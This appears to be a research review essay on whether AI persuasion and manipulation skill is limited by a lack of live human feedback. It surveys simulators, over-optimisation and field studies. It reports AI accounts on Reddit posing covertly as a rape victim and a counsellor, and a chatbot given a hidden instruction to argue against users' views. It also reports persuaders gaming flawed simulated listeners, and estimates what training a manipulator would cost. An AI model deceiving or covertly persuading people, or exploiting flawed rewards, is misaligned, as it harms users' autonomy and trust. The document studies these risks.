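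Fitting a simulator to human data doesn't always make it realistic, however. HumanLM, a small model trained to respond like people, was among the closest to real users on coding in this study. In the customer-service study it scored 46.9 out of 100, well below ordinary chat models. A simulator fitted to one kind of conversation may be unrealistic in another, so a developer probably can't use records of people asking for help with essays to build a realistic simulation of a sceptic about immigration policy.

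In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) tested how realistically a simulator can imitate users of a conversational search engine through instructions alone. Real users wrote 12.8 words per message on average, while an ordinary language model playing a user wrote 37.5. The researchers trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured its success by AUC, the chance that it rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

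The AUC for telling the ordinary simulator from real users was 0.88. Asking for short messages didn't bring it below 0.85, and neither did an automated search for better instructions. When the simulator was shown examples of real messages, the AUC was 0.94. Training a small model on real users' messages lowered the AUC to 0.45, and people who read whole dialogues couldn't pick out the simulated user either. The test used only 82 turns of conversation, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is large.

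Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the resulting error. On searches where real users found little, the ordinary simulator overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it to be brief reduced the error to 0.087, so making its messages look realistic removed only about a third of the error. The trained simulator's error was 0.014, which could be due to chance.

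### Simulated and real changes of mind

A simulator may write like a person without changing its stated opinions the way a person does. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* compared simulators with people by asking people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half of the 84 people whose ratings the researchers grouped hardly changed their opinion, ending 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on a 100-point scale. The others moved 44 points on average. They moved most early on, then drifted part of the way back.

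The researchers also tested simulated listeners with a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated that the claim was true (or false). An ordinary language model playing the listener moved about 8 points further in response to the repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved it by 89 points and GPT-5 by less than one. When the researchers ranked six persuaders by their effect on this listener, the repeater came second, ahead of four leading chat models.

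Nobody tried the repeater on the human participants, but it's hard to believe it would have beaten GPT-5. Reinforcement learning against this simulated listener could well teach a persuader to repeat itself, because that would earn high scores in training even if it didn't persuade real people.

Simulated listeners can also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. One version, which had been told how its beliefs depended on one another, moved 92 points towards letting felons vote when a persuader argued for it, but didn't move at all when it started out in favour and the persuader argued against. A persuader trained on such a listener would learn more about the model's political bias than about how to change minds.

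The study's more elaborate listener keeps separate numbers for several related beliefs and updates them by a fixed rule after each argument. It ranked the repeater last, as it should. It also scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary listener, but a language model gave those scores. In a stricter test, the researchers tried to reproduce particular people's beliefs on one topic. The two listeners had almost the same average error, 0.143 for the elaborate one and 0.145 for the ordinary one. Using another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. People vary so much that this test can't easily separate a good simulator from a bad one, but it gives little reason to think that the elaborate version has solved the problem.

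Predictions are also fairly weak in conversations closer to manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) collected 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems and asked language models to predict how far each person's belief had moved. The predictions correlated with the real changes at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for 9% to 25% of the variation. They were also systematically too high or too low. This bias may not matter much for training, because a simulator that doubled every effect would still rank messages correctly.

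The weak correlation is more serious, and as with reward models, some of it may come only from recognising which people are easily persuaded. The study also found that methods for detecting manipulative tactics did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, so rewarding a persuader for using recognised tactics would be a poor substitute for measuring the tactics' effect.

Records of real decisions can make simulated listeners more accurate. Cheng and colleagues, who trained persuaders against listeners that weigh evidence in different ways, also tried to reproduce the verdicts in 56,623 historical Old Bailey cases. For each of 446 court sessions, they used the verdicts to estimate how heavily the judge weighed prior beliefs and new evidence, then told language models to follow the resulting formula. Among stronger models, this matched the real verdicts 4.7% to 9.1% better than asking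 the model to play a judge with a described character. But predicting a verdict from the evidence is easier than predicting how someone will respond to a persuader who adapts to them.

Tests against simulators can also badly underestimate how well a model persuades real people. In the MindGames experiments by Moore and colleagues, o3 mostly failed against the rational program but did at least about as well as human persuaders when the listeners were people.

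### When more practice makes things worse

Suppose a simulator correctly predicts how people respond to most messages but is wrong about a few. Early in training, a persuader will mostly learn things that also work on real people. As it improves, it will increasingly find the messages that the simulator overrates, because those now score highest (engineers call this over-optimisation).

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate its verdicts. When they optimised answers for a small model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For a developer who generates several answers and keeps the best, they found that

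true gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write. The number a reflects what the imitation gets right and b reflects its mistakes. The true gain is greatest at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the best stopping point loses everything. Reinforcement learning gave a curve that bends more gently but also turns down. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall.

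When a developer picks the best of n answers, d is √(ln n − (n − 1)/n), which is 1.25 for 12 answers and 2.43 for a thousand. Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 12 replies. This is fairly mild optimisation, which may be one reason their gain held up with people. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started. But the large reward model in these experiments was still a model, so we can't use this curve to work out how far a persuader could be optimised before people stopped responding.

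In *Implicit Beliefs*, the persuader trained with extra weight on the listener's belief got fewer full acceptances for a similar reason. The belief score poorly separated listeners who accepted outright from those who still wanted something checked first (AUC 0.62), so a persuader could keep earning credit without getting a firm commitment.

The researchers could see this because the simulated listener reported both its belief and its decision. But if a simulator is wrong about people, it takes tests on real people, not more simulation, to show when to stop training. Detecting a 2-point difference was estimated earlier to cost about $4,000, so ten such tests would cost about $40,000 in listeners' time. If each test takes several days, the delay is significant, but far shorter than if the model practised on people throughout.

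### Persuaders that went on to meet people

One small test of the whole process, from simulated practice to real listeners, comes from charity fundraising. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) began with 1,017 real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. It's easier to see what someone should have said once you know how the other person reacted, so a language model read each finished conversation and suggested better replies for the fundraiser. Another model, fitted to the real conversations, then simulated how the rest would have gone.

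The researchers fitted this second model because ordinary chat models simulated donors who were too agreeable and too formal. They also made a "hard" version from the least successful quarter of the conversations, so that the persuader would meet some reluctant donors. Adding the simulated conversations brought the dataset to five times its original size. The persuader, a small language model, was trained by reinforcement learning on the recorded and simulated conversations together, without any live feedback.

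Fifteen people then had nine conversations each with a selection of anonymous persuaders. Participants could donate up to $2 and keep the rest. Each persuader also talked to GPT-3.5 playing four types of donor, in 400 conversations. The table shows the average reward, which depended on the size of the donation.

| Persuader | With people | With simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that copied the most successful human conversations | 0.31 | 0.42 |
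| Small model trained on conversations invented by GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Small model trained on real and reimagined conversations | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5, told to choose among persuasion strategies | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The new persuader came first in both tests, but its lead was much smaller with real people. It beat GPT-3.5 by 0.45 with simulated donors and by 0.06 with real ones. Its lead over the model that copied human fundraisers, which had the same small base model, fell from 0.43 to 0.26.

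Even that 0.26 is uncertain. The margin of error would have been about 0.26 even if all 15 people had talked to both persuaders three times. Each person had only nine conversations, too few for everyone to do this with all six persuaders in the study. The true gain could be nothing, or as large as in simulation. Hong and colleagues describe their system as greatly outperforming earlier ones with real people, which these numbers don't support. By the usual formula, about 90 different people per persuader would have been enough to detect a difference of 0.26 reliably, so a convincing test would have been quite cheap.

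The researchers have a plausible explanation for the smaller lead. Their persuader was best at answering sceptical donors, and half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, compared with a smaller share of the real ones. If so, the persuader may have learned a real skill but had no chance to use it with most of the real donors. A simulation could then exaggerate a gain by including the wrong mix of people, even if each simulated person is realistic.

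Debates between language models provide some indirect evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue for rival answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. They used a language model to select the more persuasive arguments. People who judged the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate, so arguments selected by a model evidently helped people. But the 88% measures how often people found the truth, and each debater had an opponent who could expose its mistakes, unlike a lone persuader arguing for something false.

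Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, comes closer to real negotiation. Players make private deals and then move at the same time, so they need one another's trust. A good plan depends on what the other players will agree to, whereas a strong chess move is strong against anybody. A program that learns Diplomacy by playing copies of itself, as chess programs can, may therefore learn habits that people don't share. To avoid this, Meta trained Cicero on records of human games and kept its simulated practice close to the way people play. In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

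Cicero's success is good evidence that simulation grounded in human records can prepare a system to deal with people. It's weaker evidence about persuasion, because Cicero also planned its moves very well, and a player with good plans is an attractive ally whatever they say.

A developer training a manipulator this way would need records of people being manipulated, including people who became suspicious and left. Simulators fitted to ordinary chat logs would probably simulate people who stay trusting for too long. A large criminal operation could in principle fit simulated victims to its own past conversations, but it would still have to test the trained manipulator on real people to find out whether the simulation was accurate.

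## Influence over weeks and outside experiments

Nobody can tell whether an attempt to change someone's views gradually over two months has worked until the two months are over. Feedback on a single conversation can come quickly, from paid listeners, clicks or simulated users. If a shortage of live feedback holds models back anywhere, it should be in this slower kind of influence.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

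The best evidence on slow, covert influence comes from the field experiment by Velez and colleagues. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, much like commercial chatbots, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. For four weeks the chatbot only helped people, so that they would get used to it and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into groups.

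For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The chatbot was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when people were already talking about something like jobs or taxes. Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

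| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Median words about basic income | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.069. Weekly surveys showed no sign that it built up.

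Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never came across the subject. That was after the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to the home page to create more openings. The average effect on everyone is

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached,

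and here 0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068, because the instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Reaching everybody would therefore have doubled the effect, but left it at about a fifth of what the open conversation achieved.

The remaining factor of five comes from a weaker effect on the people the chatbot did reach. It made its point in a quarter of the words, in passing, while the person was thinking about something else, and the effect had often had weeks to fade. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14, although this was not a random group. More remarks don't seem to have helped. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but were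 no more persuaded.

These results don't seem to come from a lack of skill at arguing. In a separate test, the two models on the platform moved people by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation about basic income. But the eight-week experiment gives little idea of what a skilled manipulator could do in that time, because the instruction limited the chatbot to a brief remark. A friend with the same aim might ask about your job, remember the answer and return to the subject when you were worried about money. The researchers didn't train or ask a model to do that.

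People with the hidden persuader rated the platform slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, each by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. But they used and trusted it about as much as everyone else did. A chatbot could learn through practice how far it can push people before they leave, and some of that feedback would be slow.

### Learning from an effect this small

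In the sample-size formula, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations means that σ is 1 and δ is 0.034:

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.034² ≈ 13,600.

A developer would have to follow about 13,600 people in each group for eight weeks to find out whether a hidden persuader has any effect. Detecting an effect as large as the open conversation's would require only about 120 people per group, and the result would be available the same day.

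Velez and colleagues used far fewer than 13,600 because they had asked participants about basic income several times beforehand and could adjust for their answers. Judging by the standard error, this adjustment removed about four fifths of the variance, which would reduce the requirement to about 2,800 per group. However, a developer who wants to improve a persuader has to compare versions of it. With the same adjustment, detecting a version that is 50% more effective takes the 11,000 people per group mentioned earlier, and detecting one that is 10% more effective takes about 280,000.

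A large company could afford to pay the participants. Each could earn about $56 over the eight weeks, so two groups of 11,000 would cost roughly $1.2 million. Recruiting participants is harder. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters to get 3,160 participants, and at that rate 22,000 would take about 35 million invitations. A company with a popular chatbot already has enough users and could test hundreds of versions on them at once, but a hundred consecutive eight-week rounds would still take more than 15 years.

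Most of the steps don't take eight weeks to check. The developer can see from a log at once whether the chatbot found an opening, and within minutes whether the user took up the subject. The developer can improve the arguments in short paid chats. It takes longer to learn how the steps work in combination, such as whether five casual remarks influence the user more than one long discussion.

A quick substitute for live feedback can also mislead. The researchers developed their instruction in two days by replaying the openings of participants' earlier conversations and counting how often the chatbot mentioned basic income. The final version did so in 23% to 30% of the replays, but the figure fell to 3.4% in real use. Participants had spent the first month on set tasks such as researching economic data, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up than everyday use did. Offline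 testing failed seriously here, but a few days of live use would have revealed the failure.

### How long a change of mind lasts

A developer who trains on immediate reactions is relying on the effects of different methods to fade at about the same rate. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's effect had shrunk to about 40% of its original size after a month. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, about 1% would have been left after five months. But in the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues waited five to ten months, and about 14% of the AI's effect remained. The two studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that most of an effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

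The human persuaders did worse, with their average effect, across everyone from online workers to champion debaters, falling from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did, whereas one might expect its effect to fade faster if models needed slow feedback to change minds durably. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

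Other kinds of change vary in how long they last. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans see environmental policy, but most of the effect was gone within a week. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. This effect had not detectably faded after two weeks, although the margin of error allows for a loss of up to half of it.

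The studies differ too much to show which methods of persuasion have the longest-lasting effects, but they do show that a developer can't assume all effects fade at the same rate. The developer could measure the rate once for each kind of change and reuse it, as long as training didn't then favour methods that work immediately and wear off.

### Becoming attached to a chatbot

A manipulator with weeks to work might try to win someone's affection first. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied whether a chatbot can do this. The researchers, several of them from the AI Security Institute, made five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They added different amounts of a pattern called a steering vector to the model's internal activity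 to make each version. 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. People grew sadder about conversations ending, and those with the warmer versions were about six points sadder on average. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, an effect not seen after a single conversation. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers compare to the early signs of dependence. The month brought no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health.

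Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. That is a bigger problem for a developer who wants satisfied users than for a manipulator, because the same moderately warm version scored highest for both engagement and attachment. Someone who had picked the version people found most engaging would probably have picked the one they became most attached to.

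The model was also not trained on whether people became attached to it. The researchers fitted the steering vector to artificial examples and checked with 297 people that it worked as intended. Attachment then grew over four weeks without further training, so a developer can cause a slow effect without first observing it.

On a scale where zero is the unmodified model and one is the warmest version, attachment was greatest at 0.5. Commercial models may already be moving toward that level. The researchers tested 100 models from different developers, and the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, with a clear upward trend since 2023. They suspect that training on people's immediate preferences is causing the trend.

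Familiarity alone may account for some of a model's influence over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model on five consecutive days. Changes in how close people felt to the model and how competent they thought it was came mainly from repeated contact. Giving the model information about the participants had less effect on these perceptions, but it did affect how they shared information and sought advice.

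People can be attached to a chatbot without obeying it, and neither study tested whether those who felt closest to the model would follow bad advice from it or hand over money. The studies also don't show how a fraudster who has spent two months building trust would know when to ask for a loan.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes an experiment outside the laboratory that found a large effect on people who didn't know they were in a study. It took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used accounts that looked like ordinary users' to answer 1,061 posts with AI-written comments.

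For each post, models wrote 16 draft replies and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time. The rate was 18% when the models also had the author's likely age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from old posts. Human comments earned a delta about 3% of the time. Replies from a model trained to imitate comments that had won deltas earned one 9% of the time, but this test used a different mixture of models, so imitation may not fully explain the lower rate. Copying successful conversations also gained almost nothing in the 2025 study of political issues.

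None of the people arguing with these accounts had consented, and the researchers had profiled some of them. A university ethics committee approved the plan, and a researcher checked every comment for harmful content. Even so, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

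Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought, calls the experiment unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow ethical rules. The experiment does bring the evidence closer to actual manipulation, but the results don't show whether the invented identities helped, because the researchers didn't compare replies with and without them.

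The comparison with human commenters is also rough. The researchers discarded 583 posts that had since disappeared, and people may be more likely to delete a post after some kinds of discussion than others. If every discarded post had ended without a delta, the AI's rate would have been about 8%, still well above the human rate of 3%. The human figure includes careless comments, but these don't explain the whole gap, because the AI that saw only the post did better than about 96% of experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. More basically, a delta records what someone said in public soon after reading a comment. Some posters may have awarded one out of politeness, and nobody asked them a month later whether they still held the new view.

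Both field experiments involved hidden persuasion by models that had no live practice at it. It worked on ChangeMyView, where users had asked to read arguments on a subject they chose, but barely worked on the chatbot platform, where people wanted help with something else. That difference probably matters more than anything the models knew about people.

### Little sign of an effect elsewhere

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for AI's influence in public life and found almost none. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and did worse than the polls had predicted. When one campaign used AI to text voters, only 1.7% replied. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations had reached much of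 a real audience, and some operators had the model write replies to their own posts.

Most of this is weak evidence about skill. The AI-made advertisements didn't involve conversation, where the experiments found AI most persuasive. Many other things affect elections, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches.

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and founding movements. Linch estimates that mid-2026 models rank between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings. Outside the laboratory, Linch places them only between the average person and a professional, largely because the world seems to have changed little.

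Lack of skill is only one possible reason for that. People may not be paying attention, few persuaders may be using AI well, or there may be effects nobody has measured. Of these, only lack of skill would point to a shortage of practice, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the gap it explains.

Suppose the campaign's AI had been as good as the one that beat the expert debaters, and moved everyone who replied by 13 points. With 1.7% of people replying, the average shift across all the voters it contacted would be

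0.017 × 13 ≈ 0.2 points on a 100-point scale.

No poll could detect that effect, whether the campaign had a superb persuader or a mediocre one. The lack of a visible effect is therefore very weak evidence about the persuader's skill.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks getting people's attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Running the AI costs very little, so most of the expense is presumably getting someone to listen.

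Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for experiments may not hold their beliefs very strongly. That may be true of some, but in the contest with experts, 48% of the listeners who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI. Weakly held beliefs are an even poorer explanation for the basic income experiment, because the volunteers who barely responded to hidden persuasion came from the same pool as those who responded strongly to open persuasion.

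Getting people's attention is also a skill. A good canvasser can keep people from closing the door, and a model might learn to write text messages that more people answer. But feedback on this skill is quick. By the usual sample-size formula, a campaign could detect a rise in the reply rate from 1.7% to 2% by sending each version of a message to about 32,000 people, and most replies would arrive within days. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, so if AI is bad at getting people to answer, a shortage of live feedback is probably not the reason.

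It may just be early. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that were still experimenting with AI texting in the midterms, partly to hear from voters rather than persuade them. Linch observes that people in industries that depend on persuasion seem to use language models about as much as other office workers do, and far less than programmers. If the models were as good at selling as at programming, Linch argues, salespeople would have rushed to use them. This is a fair argument against the view that AI has already mastered sales. However, many salespeople work by voice or face to face, and we can learn little about that work from typed experiments. An industry can also be slow to adopt something that works.

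The case for missing skill is strongest for influence that depends on a long relationship or on overcoming someone's suspicions over several weeks, because neither laboratory experiments nor quick feedback cover it. One could test for missing skill by repeating the basic income experiment with human experts writing some of the hidden remarks. If the experts did no better than the model under the same restrictions, the restrictions would be what limited the model. If they did much better, the model would lack a skill that people learn, though it might still learn it from their transcripts.

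Some influence may also have gone undetected. The estimated effect of hidden persuasion on a vote about basic income was one percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. An experiment with 3,160 people could easily miss a real shift of one point, which could be enough to decide a close election.

People are also starting to ask chatbots political questions on their own initiative. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans now turn to AI for election information, and that chatbots sometimes recommend candidates. Such requests are still a tiny part of chatbot use. In late September 2026, about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But people who ask have already given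 the chatbot the attention that the hidden persuader lacked, and election results are far too coarse to show what effect the answers had.
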